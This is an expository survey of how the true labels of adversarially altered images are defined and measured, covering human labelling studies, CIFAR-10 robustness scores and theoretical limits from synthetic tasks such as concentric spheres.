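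Nobody can look up the true label of an altered picture. The picture probably no longer matches any real scene, and Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that its real class is philosophically hard to define. If the true label is the object that was in front of the camera, no edit can change it, even one that paints a pear over an apple, and the fixed-label definition is right however large the allowed change. If the label should describe what the altered picture shows, someone has to look at it. Elsayed and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the label that people gave the clean image and assuming that their changes are too small to alter the class.

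The Bayes-optimal classifier gives a definite label that anyone who knows the process can calculate, even where people have no useful opinion, as with the rods cut by two machines. But it gives no label for inputs that the process never produces. Petersen and Zech illustrate this with data that lie on a single line. Suppose every input is a point (a, b) with b = 0, and its true label is positive when a is above zero. The rules "positive if a > 0" and "positive if a + 3b > 0" both label every such point correctly, so both are Bayes-optimal. If an attacker moves the point (0.5, 0) to (0.5, −0.2), the first rule still labels it positive but the second now labels it negative, and the data cannot show which is right.

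Petersen and Zech prove that a Bayes-optimal rule has no adversarial examples if every possible input either can occur in the data or belongs to no class. If some inputs belong to a class but cannot occur in the data, the rule can have adversarial examples. To decide which answers are wrong on such inputs, they use their ground-truth classifier, which they interpret as the way a person would classify the input. The probabilistic standard therefore still depends on human judgement for altered images.

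### Inputs with no right answer

Some altered images show none of the classes, so both Tramèr and colleagues and Petersen and Zech let the ground truth return "no label" for them. Meng instead uses "no label" for inputs that seem unlikely to come from the process that generates the task's data. A legible 7 drawn over a chequerboard does not look like an ordinary MNIST image, so it could have no label under Meng's definition but would be a 7 under the other two.

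This choice can change a robustness score considerably. Suppose an attacker makes 100 altered images of digits. Sixty still show the original digit, 20 show a different digit and 20 show no digit. The table compares three classifiers, two of which can decline to answer.

| Scoring rule | Always repeats the original label | Always right, and declines if there is no digit | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
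| Fixed label | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| True label, leaving out images with no digit | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| True label, counting any digit as wrong if there is none | 60% | 100% | 20% |
| Meng's rule | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Under Meng's rule, declining is correct for any adversarial input, even one that clearly shows a 7. This is reasonable for a defence meant to detect attacks, and the rule still counts declining an ordinary image as an error. But it makes the scores hard to compare with those of a classifier that has to name a digit, which can't earn credit by declining. Under this rule, MagNet's accuracy on MNIST was above 99% for nine of ten attacks by someone who did not know the details of the defence.

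The effect is greater when a test uses the worst altered version of each image. On MNIST, a budget of 0.5 allows any image to be turned into a grey square. If the test counts every digit as a wrong answer for that square, any classifier that has to name a digit has a robust accuracy of zero. If the test leaves out inputs with no label, the square doesn't affect the score.

### Why a program cannot simply check the label

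A program that could tell whether a change preserves the true label would remove the need to ask people, but it would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues made the same argument about a distance measure aligned with the true labels. Anyone with such a program could classify a new image of a digit by comparing it with one stored example of each digit and returning the digit that matches. If the program were always right, including about altered images, this procedure would be a perfectly robust classifier. So to test a model's robustness perfectly, a researcher would first need a perfectly robust model.

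Partial checks are possible despite the circularity. A program that can answer "unsure" might confirm, without any knowledge of digits, that a change smaller than one brightness step is harmless. Fixed-label tests with very small budgets depend on this kind of check. It doesn't help with larger changes, because only some of them alter the class. People can judge those changes, slowly and at some cost, because they can already classify images. But their answers depend on how researchers show the images and which question they ask.

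### How time and wording affect the answer

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether changes designed to fool computers also affect people who see an image only briefly. They added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blurring of the human eye, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. The changes were 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which is visible, but they judged this too small to change the class that someone with unlimited time would choose.

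Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns that interrupted further visual processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Some images were unaltered. Others had the same kind of change, but the team turned it upside down before adding it to the photograph. These images served as a control because any noise can make a picture harder to recognise. The upside-down changes were statistically almost identical to the real ones but had very little effect on two other networks used for testing.

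On average, people were less accurate on the attacked images than on either control, although the difference from the upside-down control was only borderline for spiders and snakes. Of the 35 people who classified cats and dogs, 29 did worse on attacked images than on clean ones, and 22 did worse than on the upside-down control. In another condition, neither available answer was right. For example, people had to label an aeroplane altered towards "dog" as either a cat or a dog. People in this condition chose the attacker's class more than half the time, so the changes influenced which class they chose as well as making the images less clear.

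Elsayed and colleagues conclude that they fooled people without changing the true class, because people with unlimited time generally still gave the original answer. Their evidence is informal. They invite readers to look at the pictures, and for one spider that many people mistook for a snake, they cite an email survey of 13 participants. If they are right, hurried viewers can label an image differently from unhurried ones, so a study with very short viewing times would overcount changes of true label.

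The label people give an image also depends on the question and the available answers. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments with 1,800 people. In most of them, participants had to guess what label a computer had given an image. Several experiments used 48 artificial patterns that a network classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob that it labelled "bagel". When people chose between the network's label and a random one from the set, they picked the network's 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows the share of participants, and of images, for which agreement with the network was better than chance.

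| Task | Participants | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between the network's label and a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Choose between the network's first and second choices | 91% | 71% |
| Guess the network's label from 48 options | 88% | 79% |
| Answer "What is this?" from the same 48 options | 90% | 81% |
| Guess how a network misread an altered digit | 89% | 73% |

These results do not mean that the blob's true label is "bagel". Participants could not answer "none of these", and Zhou and Firestone doubt that they would have recognised most of the objects without a list of labels. Zhou and Firestone also distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, a distinction that a forced choice cannot capture. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one.

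In the digit experiment, participants had to choose which other digit each altered image resembled, and the original digit was not an option. Earlier research had found that people still saw the original digit in such images. People could therefore label an altered 4 as a 4 when asked what it shows, and as a 7 when asked which other digit it resembles. To find an image's true label, researchers should ask participants what it shows and include the original class and "none of these" among the answers.

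### When people disagree

People do not always agree about unaltered images, even with plenty of time and a clear question. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, measured this disagreement for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people, about 51 per image, and published them as CIFAR-10H. Participants had no time limit and chose from all ten classes, whose positions on the screen varied between participants. Each person classified 200 images, with an obvious one every 20 trials to check attention.

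Peterson and colleagues argue that the full distribution of answers is a better label than the most common answer alone, because disagreement carries information about the image. They trained eight types of network on both kinds of label. Using the full distributions raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the images least like the training data.

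Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, use CIFAR-10H to measure how doubtful each recorded label is. Let c be the label recorded for image x, and let η with subscript y be the share of people who choose class y. The image's label uncertainty is

$$u(x)=1-\eta_c(x)+\max_{y\neq c}\eta_y(x)$$

If everyone chooses the recorded label, the uncertainty is 0. If people split evenly between that label and one other, it is 1. If everyone chooses the same other label, it is 2, which means that the recorded label is wrong. For an image recorded as a cat, with 45 votes for cat and 6 for dog, it is 1 − 45/51 + 6/51, or about 0.24. More than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images score below 0.1. With 51 votes, a score below 0.1 means that at most two people chose another label, assuming they chose the same one.

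Zhang and Evans use this measure to estimate the highest robustness that any classifier could achieve under the error-region definition. Earlier estimates start from the fact that real classifiers make some mistakes. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs, an attacker can succeed from any input that the allowed change can move into that 5%. Robustness is highest when the error region has as few other inputs nearby as possible, so that case gives an upper limit. But these estimates don't use the labels, so the best error region may consist of inputs that no sensible classifier would get wrong.

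Suppose two equally common classes follow bell curves centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The true boundary is at 0, and an attacker can move an input by up to 0.5. A 5% error region is hardest to reach at the far end of one curve, where the attacker can reach it from about 11% of inputs. But inputs there are the easiest to classify, so a real classifier is more likely to err by putting its boundary slightly to one side of 0. The resulting 5% error region is next to the true boundary, where more inputs are nearby, and the attacker can reach it from about 14% of inputs.

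Zhang and Evans therefore consider only error regions whose average label uncertainty is at least a minimum they set to match the mistakes of leading models. They found that those models tend to fail on images with much higher label uncertainty than randomly chosen ones. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5, the new limits on robustness are much lower than earlier ones. They conclude that images with uncertain labels may explain more of the models' weakness than the geometry of the data, and they suggest letting classifiers abstain on such images.

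The lower limits apply only to classifiers that make about as many mistakes as today's models, on similarly doubtful images. A classifier with fewer errors, or with errors on different images, could exceed them. The votes also concern unaltered images, so we can use them to find images that were ambiguous from the start, but not to tell whether an attack has changed an image's class. Determining that requires a new study with the altered images.

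### How to run a sound study

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) provides a detailed procedure for studying how people see altered images. The study tested six attacks that have no limit on pixel changes. Three recolour a photograph, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. Participants judged whether each image looked modified, but did not name its class. Much of the design would also suit a study of true labels.

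Before the main task, each participant had to pass a colour-blindness test with five images and a comprehension test, which required identifying the modified image in at least five of six pairs. The study also included six attention checks, and participants who failed two were excluded. Of the 128 people invited to the first study, 74 remained. Seventeen failed the colour-blindness test, even though all had reported normal colour vision, 16 failed the comprehension test, 5 failed the attention checks and 16 dropped out for other reasons.

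Each remaining participant rated 50 real and 50 altered images on a five-point scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), which can separate mild suspicion from certainty. The team assigned images at random, so participants did not necessarily see both versions of the same photograph. The 346 participants gave 34,600 ratings. Simulations with data from the first three studies showed that 50 people per attack were enough for a stable average.

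Fazlija and colleagues also explain how to test a claim that people cannot notice a change. The usual statistical test checks for a difference between real and altered images. If no difference is found, the images may look equally real, or the study may be too small. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the difference is smaller than a limit set in advance, here 0.2 points. A researcher who claims that an attack preserves true labels needs the same kind of evidence.

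All six attacks failed the equivalence test by a wide margin. The table shows the average ratings and those from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that the team tried as a cheap substitute for human raters.

| Attack | Type | People, real images | People, altered images | GPT-4o, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Recolouring | 0.92 | −1.06 | −0.91 |
| cAdv | Recolouring | 0.92 | −1.67 | −1.41 |
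| NCF | Recolouring | 1.03 | −1.69 | −1.50 |
| DA | Diffusion | 1.00 | −1.39 | −1.51 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 0.59 | −0.52 | 0.50 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 0.72 | −1.16 | −0.63 |

Every study needs its own unaltered controls. People rated real images from the same collection lower when the altered images mixed in with them were harder to spot, and ratings of altered images alone would not reveal this effect.

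GPT-4o's ratings broadly matched people's for four attacks, but it rated most AdvPP images as real. Standard measures of image quality did worse. A score combining them ranked NCF best, although people found its changes the most obvious. GPT-4o could rate 2,966 altered images for about $4.90, compared with about £215 for a study with people, so it may be useful for a first check.

Whether people notice a change and whether they see a different class are separate questions. A person can be certain that someone has recoloured a photograph of a lizard and still be certain that it shows a lizard. A 3 might also be redrawn so skilfully that it looks like an untouched 5. Fazlija and colleagues define an adversarial example as one where the most common human label stays the same and people do not notice the modification. Their ratings test only the second requirement. ACA's images may not meet the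 first, because they are new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

In a study of true labels, raters would have to give the class of each image, and each image would need more judgements. The NCF study had 3,050 ratings of about 2,700 altered images, or roughly one each. That is enough to estimate an average for the attack, but not to label any single image.

The number of viewers also affects how reliable an agreement threshold is. Suppose 60% of all possible viewers would see a new digit in an altered image, and the threshold is 70%. The image should not count as changed, but it has a 38% chance of reaching the threshold with 10 viewers and about a 10% chance with 50.

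Peterson and colleagues paid each participant $1.50, so collecting about 51 judgements for each of 10,000 images cost around $3,900. Labelling a single set of altered images is affordable at that rate, but most attacks produce different images for each model, and each new set needs new judgements.

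## How often do standard image tests change what people see?

The standard CIFAR-10 test, which has an L∞ budget of 8/255, relies on the assumption that no allowed change alters a photograph's true label. Few researchers have checked this by showing altered images to people. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using the model that tops the RobustBench list. They judged that 727 of the 10,000 test images no longer fitted their recorded labels after the attack.

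### A predicted ceiling near 90%

The study began with a question about scale. Ordinary classifiers label nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph correctly, but the best robust accuracy in early 2024 was about 71%. To see whether more computing power would close the gap, the team trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on up to 100 million artificial images. They then fitted a formula, called a scaling law, to the networks' loss on attacked test images:

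$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow, leaving only the loss E. If the artificial images matched real ones perfectly, E would be 0.48. A second fit converts the loss L to accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which gives a maximum accuracy of about 90%.

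The ceiling depends heavily on the assumptions. With images from one of the team's best generators, E is 0.56 and the ceiling is about 84%. A more complex formula, fitted to more of the training runs, puts E at 0.52 for perfect images, which gives about 87%. These ceilings are extrapolations, since the best network in the study scored 73.71%. That network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million examples. The team estimated that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

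The leftover loss could mean the formula is wrong or that some attacked images no longer show what their labels say. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the images to find out.

### The images that fooled the model

The best network misclassified 2,629 test images after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the research team assigned each altered image to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They then did the same for the originals. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, also classified the altered versions. On average, the three people classified 64% of the altered images correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

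An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the recorded label, or if one gave it with high confidence. The team included confidence because people sometimes guess correctly without recognising anything, but their confident answers were usually right. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

About 39% of the invalid images, or roughly 284, were "deceptive", meaning the network and a majority of the people gave the same wrong class. In the published examples, the attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs. The other 443 or so were "ambiguous" and showed no clear object. If people are the reference classifier, a deceptive image has a new true label and the network's new answer matches it, but the fixed-label definition still counts that answer as a failure.

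The 727 invalid images make up 7.27% of the test set. The estimated human error rate is higher, at 9.54%, because it measures how often an individual person is wrong. To get this estimate, the team assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 altered images that the network got right. The published scores imply the following breakdown:

| Group of test images | Images | Errors by an average person |
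|---|---|---|
| Network correct (not shown to people) | 7,371 | 0, by assumption |
| Network wrong, image judged valid | 1,902 | about 328 |
| Network wrong, image judged invalid | 727 | about 626 |
| Total | 10,000 | 954 |

About a third of the human errors were therefore on images judged valid. One or two of the three people could misread such an image while the others recognised it.

### Removing invalid images from the score

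Without the 727 invalid images, the network classifies 7,371 of the remaining 9,273 correctly, which raises its score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. Both gain about 6 percentage points, so the network is still about 17 points behind people. Invalid images therefore help explain why the network scores so far below 100%, but almost none of the gap between it and the human estimate.

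That distance is not a fair comparison of the network with people. The attack searched for changes that would fool the network, and the team acknowledges that people might do worse against an attack aimed at them. The estimate also cannot show people doing worse than the network, because it counts them as correct on every image that the network got right.

Deleting invalid images removes the deceptive ones, where the network agreed with most of the people. If we counted those answers as correct and left out only the ambiguous images, the network would be correct on 7,655 out of 9,557 images, or about 80.1%.

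Deleting images can also hide real failures. AutoAttack may have made a horse look like a dog when another allowed change would have fooled the network and left the horse recognisable. Under Suggala and colleagues' definition, the attacker must preserve the true label. The network's score would then be between the current 73.71%, if all 727 images also have valid versions that fool it, and 80.98%, if none do. This range assumes that AutoAttack missed no other failures and that the validity judgements are right.

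Bartoldson and colleagues call for attacks that produce only valid images. Such an attack would need a perfect label checker, which is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Filtering after the attack is easier, but the list of 727 images applies to only one network, because AutoAttack alters the same photographs differently for another. People would have to judge the new versions.

The problem also affects training. In one of the team's examples, the weaker attack used in adversarial training changed a picture of a horse into one that could show a horse or a dog. Training on such an image with the label "horse" encourages over-robustness. The team suggest removing invalid images from training too, but they did not measure how common these images are or test whether removing them helps.

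### How reliable is the count?

The three raters belonged to the team, knew that the images had been altered, and saw running totals of their accuracy and their agreement with the network. They were also familiar with CIFAR-10, whose photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and they worked at their own pace. People unfamiliar with the dataset might have failed to recognise more images. The result also depends on the individual judgement of only three people, who had to choose a class even when they couldn't see one.

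Images that have become unclear can still count as valid under the validity rule. Suppose an altered photograph is halfway between a horse and a dog, and each of the four raters picks one of the two at random. At least two will pick the recorded class 69% of the time, so the image will usually count as valid.

The count could also be too high because the rule doesn't require that people could recognise the original image. The 2,629 images include all 632 test images that the network misclassified before any attack. The team report that people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals. If they mean percentage points, people misread about 11% of the originals, or nearly 300 images. Some of the 727 may therefore have been unclear or wrongly labelled from the start.

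A larger gap is that nobody showed people the 7,371 images that the network got right. If the network still labeled an altered image "horse" when people would call it a dog, the study counted an over-robust mistake as a success. Robust MNIST models often made this mistake at much larger budgets, but the study doesn't show whether it happens for photographs at 8/255. AutoAttack also isn't designed to change what people see, and an attack that was could probably change the true labels of more images.

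The match between the human estimate of 90.46% and the predicted ceiling of about 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human figure relies on the untested assumption about the 7,371 images and the ceiling could be several points lower.

### Why photographs of different classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found apparent evidence against invalid images. For each image in four datasets, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel value. The table shows the smallest of these distances, in brightness steps out of 255, after they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a selection of ImageNet classes.

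| Dataset | Usual budget | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair between test and training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness steps at some pixel, nearly seven times the usual perturbation limit of 8. Two images can be altered into the same image within that limit only if the originals are within 16 steps of each other at every pixel, so the fixed-label definition never assigns two different labels to the same altered version of these photographs.

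Yang and colleagues proved that if all possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, some rule is both perfectly accurate and robust to any change of up to r. The rule gives an input the class of the nearest possible example. If an attacker changes an image of a horse by less than r, the result is still less than r from a horse image and more than r from any image of another class, so the rule still labels it a horse. They concluded that a classifier for such data can be robust without losing accuracy, and they attributed the trade-off between the two to training methods. The robust methods they tested did much better on training images than on test images, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the difference.

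Even if the nearest photograph of a dog is more than 50 steps away from a horse, a change of 8 steps might still make the horse look like a dog, because the altered image, like the redrawn MNIST digits, does not have to match anything in the collection. Two separate photographs nearly always differ in background, pose and lighting, and this measure of distance counts only the largest difference in any pixel value. An attacker can keep the horse's background and pose and change only the details that help people recognise the animal. The dataset is very unlikely to contain a dog in the same pose against the same background, so its distances do not show how close such an image would be.

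Yang and colleagues recognise that they measured only collected images, and suggest that close pairs from different classes may exist but be too rare to appear in the test sets. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), however, treats their result as a minimum distance between real-world objects of different classes, which the measurements cannot establish.

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the other examples of its own class. A rule that copies the label of the nearest collected image can therefore be wrong even without an attack. The ideal rule in the theorem would still be right because it has access to every possible example.

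The two studies are also compatible because the theorem uses the fixed-label definition. If an image of a horse is altered within the budget, the ideal rule still labels it "horse", even if everyone now sees a dog. A perfect fixed-label score on the CIFAR-10 test images may therefore be possible, but a model that reached it would label any deceptive images differently from people. A model that classified every image as people do would score below 100%.

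### How small changes affect people

Earlier experiments also found that altered images can mislead people, although with larger changes than the CIFAR-10 test allows. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, reports three studies with 399 participants in total. Each person classified 25 images, which were either unaltered, altered to fool a network while still looking like the originals, or altered to mislead people as well. For CIFAR-10, the researchers attacked the robust network of Mądry and colleagues. They used a standard measure of visual similarity to make each altered image look more or less like the original. In the L∞ study, they raised or lowered this similarity after every step of the attack. In the L2 study, they used it only to choose the attack's starting image.

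| Distance from the original | Unaltered | Altered to look similar | Altered to look different |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixel value changed by more than 0.1 (L∞) | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| Straight-line distance of 6 (L2) | 93% | 89% | 57% |

The percentages are people's average accuracy. Two changes of the same size had very different effects, so a distance limit alone cannot guarantee that an image keeps its class. However, the L∞ limit of 0.1 is about 26 brightness steps, three times the usual limit, and Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller limits might prevent the problem.

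People's average confidence in their answers also fell, from 4.45 out of 5 on the unaltered photographs to 3.04 on the L∞ images designed to look different, so many of these images had probably become unclear without clearly showing another class. In the MNIST study, by contrast, a researcher redrew digits by changing about 4.5% of the pixels. People gave the original digit only 3% of the time, with an average confidence of 4.19.

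*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that none of the distance measures it tested matched people's perception of small changes. It tested the whole family of distances that includes L0, L2 and L∞, along with several alternatives, such as distances between a network's internal features.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that the choice of network to attack matters a great deal. They used larger photographs, 224 pixels on each side, from nine animal categories such as dog, bird and crab. They altered the photographs by attacking either an ordinary network or one of three adversarially trained versions of it. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose a category, with no time limit.

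With an L2 budget of 30, attacks on an ordinary network hardly affected people, but attacks on a network trained to resist L2 changes of up to 3 made people choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When these attacks targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target category within the same budget had almost no effect.

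Short viewing times do not seem to explain these results, because the disruption was much the same from 100 to 800 milliseconds. But the experiment did not test unlimited viewing, and some images had ratings from only two people, which is too few to settle an image's label.

The budget also makes it hard to apply the result to standard tests. If every colour value in an image of this size changes by 8/255, the usual limit, the total L2 distance is about 12. A budget of 30 is well above that, though still much less than the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs. With the most effective network, the budget had to reach about 9 before people chose the target category 10% of the time, and a change of that size can still exceed 8/255 at some pixels. The experiment shows that people are sensitive to carefully chosen changes, but it doesn't measure how often changes within 8/255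 alter a photograph's true label.

### Why attacks on robust models look meaningful

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) explain in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that repeatedly changing an image to raise an ordinary network's score for "dog" usually produces a grainy version of the original. With an adversarially trained network, the image comes to look like a dog. They found the same effect with randomised smoothing, another way to make classifiers robust, so adversarial training is not the only way to produce it.

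*Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models* (2022) gives a geometric explanation. Natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. An ordinary network's decision boundary runs close to this surface and nearly parallel to it, so an attacker can cross the boundary with a tiny, visually meaningless step off the surface. Robust training makes such steps harder to find, so an attack has to change parts of the image that the network uses to recognise objects. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) reports the prevailing hypothesis that robust networks use features closer to those of human vision.

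If so, invalid images should be rare in tests of weak models and more common in tests of strong ones, even at the same budget. The relationship may not be simple. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, attacks on a network trained with an L2 budget of 10 were less effective on people than attacks on a network trained with a budget of 3. No study has tested the prediction directly by counting invalid images across a range of CIFAR-10 models.

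A robust network's answer still cannot replace a person's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared people with ImageNet models from the RobustBench list and found that a model can pass the robustness test while drawing category boundaries very different from people's. When a robust network changes its answer, someone has to look at the image to find out whether the true label changed or the network made a mistake.

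### Newer evidence and current scores

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study by Bartoldson's team on a larger scale in 2025 or 2026, or to have published new labels for a leading model's attacked CIFAR-10 images. The closest evidence is an anecdote in Fort (2025), *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, which corrects an earlier attack in which a programming error let changes accumulate to as much as 160 brightness steps. Attacks that stayed within 8 steps also sometimes seemed to change what people saw. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two such images with a short list of possible classes. Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the model had. These two selected images show that this can happen within the usual budget, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

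People often notice changes of this size. In a trial in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), they identified altered images more than 80% of the time at 8/255. But visible noise does not necessarily change an image's class. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested an attack that covers photographs with geometric patterns. Six people, choosing from ten classes, still named the right one more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty. This was a small study of a different attack, but it shows that researchers can check whether images keep their true class as part of a robustness test.

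The RobustBench leaderboard still uses recorded labels and includes invalid images. Its best CIFAR-10 score at 8/255 rose from 44.04% for a model published in 2018 to 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. The 2024 model, from Bartoldson's team, was still first in April 2026, and the second-placed model was a modified version of it. Bunzel lists 98 robust models for this test, none published after 2024, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%.

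The top five models on the leaderboard are within about 3 percentage points of one another, while the invalid images found for the leading model make up 7.27% of its test. A model could therefore rank as more robust by keeping the recorded label on images that now show something else.

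## What do experiments with fully known true labels show?

To test altered photographs, researchers need people to supply the true labels, but people are slow and costly, and they sometimes disagree. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the data with a program, which might pick a random point on a sphere or draw a random curve. Because the program also contains the rule that separates the classes, it can compute the true label of an altered input. Researchers can then check whether an attack changed the true label or only the model's answer, and sometimes whether any model could do better. However, the data are simpler than photographs, and some of the results depend on that simplicity.

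### Errors close to nearly every point

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*, introduced the task of telling which of two concentric spheres a random point lies on. The spheres are in 500-dimensional space and have radii of 1 and 1.3. The true label depends only on a point's distance from the centre, so labelling points "inner" below 1.15 and "outer" above it is always right. Later work used this task to illustrate over-robustness.

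The researchers trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then attacked it by moving points along the sphere they came from, correcting the distance from the centre after every step. Each altered point therefore kept its true label and was still an input that the process could have produced. The attack found errors. On the inner sphere, a random point was on average only 0.18 from an error, although the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. These are errors under every definition, because the network was right about the original point and changed its answer while the true label stayed the same.

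A simpler network shows how a model can be almost perfect and still make errors near inputs it classifies correctly. It rotates the input, multiplies the square of each of the 500 coordinates by a weight, adds up the results and answers "inner" if the total is below 1. This rule is always right if every weight is between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. With unlimited training data, the network learned weights in this range. With a million training points, more than 300 of the 500 weights were outside it, yet the network's estimated error rate was no higher than one in 100 billion.

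The wrong weights cause few errors on random points because each coordinate contributes a similar small amount, so the effects of weights that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by shifting a point towards the axes with the largest weights. For example, a point on the inner sphere that lies entirely along an axis with a weight of 1.2 has a total of 1.2, so the network places it on the outer sphere.

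Gilmer and colleagues started the network with correct weights and trained it further. Its average loss fell, but some weights moved out of the correct range, and within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors.

The task itself can be solved robustly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, with or without an attack, after a modest amount of training data. It works because two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly always about √2 times the radius apart. Two inner points are therefore about 1.41 apart, while an inner and an outer point are about 1.64 apart. If many training points lie within a distance slightly above 1.41 of a new point, the new point must be on the inner sphere, and moving it slightly doesn't change this result.

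### Why high dimension brings errors close

Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every classifier for this task. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, at most one half, and let d be the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. In n dimensions, d can be at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The numerator is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a share μ of a bell curve lies. For an error rate of 1%, it is 2.33, so the average distance in 500 dimensions is at most about 0.10. To double that distance, a classifier would have to reduce its error rate to about two in a million.

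The reason is easier to see on a globe where all of a classifier's errors lie in a cap around the north pole. For a given total area of errors, this arrangement puts the nearest error as far as possible, on average, from a random point. On a globe with a radius of 1, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins 0.98 above the plane of the equator, and a point on the equator is about 1.27 from the cap.

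The squares of a point's 500 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.045. Height is one of those coordinates, so nearly all points are very close to the equator. To contain the highest 1% of points, the cap has to extend down to a height of only 0.10, which puts it within a short distance of nearly all the other points.

The team compared this limit with 60 networks of three types, trained on different amounts of data. The measured distance was close to the largest possible for each network's error rate, so on this task a model can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors, although this does not prove that none exist.

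### The same limit for random bits

Diochnos and colleagues proved a matching result for strings of n random bits, using the error-region definition. Whatever the true rule and the classifier, an attacker can raise the risk from μ to μ′ by flipping about

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu')-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)\right)$$

bits in each string. With 10,000 bits and an initial error rate of 1%, about 117 flips are enough to raise the risk to 50%, and about 234 raise it to 99%. These figures come from an approximation for long strings, which agrees with direct calculation at this length. A simpler formula that they proved for every length gives 152 and 304.

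The number of 1s in a string corresponds to height on the globe. Among random strings of 10,000 bits, the count averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The 1% of strings with the fewest 1s have about 4,884 or fewer. If a classifier is wrong on exactly those strings, its errors are as hard to reach as possible. Even then, an attacker can start from any string with at most 5,000 1s, which is half of all strings, and reach the error region by changing about 117 of the 1s to 0s, just over 1% of the bits.

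The result assumes that every string is equally likely and that the classifier makes some errors. It doesn't apply to a perfect classifier because the proof starts from the misclassified strings and measures how quickly the set of strings within reach of an error grows with each flip. Even with an error rate of one in a million, about 240 flips raise the risk to 50%. But if a classifier is wrong on a single string out of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, an attacker typically needs about 5,000 flips to reach it.

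Some other limits apply even to a perfect classifier. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) considers points on a sphere and images in the space of all possible pixel values. If a class occupies enough of the space, nearly every point in it is close to the class boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives limits for data from a smooth generator, a program in which small changes to the settings produce small changes to the image. Gilmer and colleagues point out that even a perfect classifier is vulnerable in this sense.

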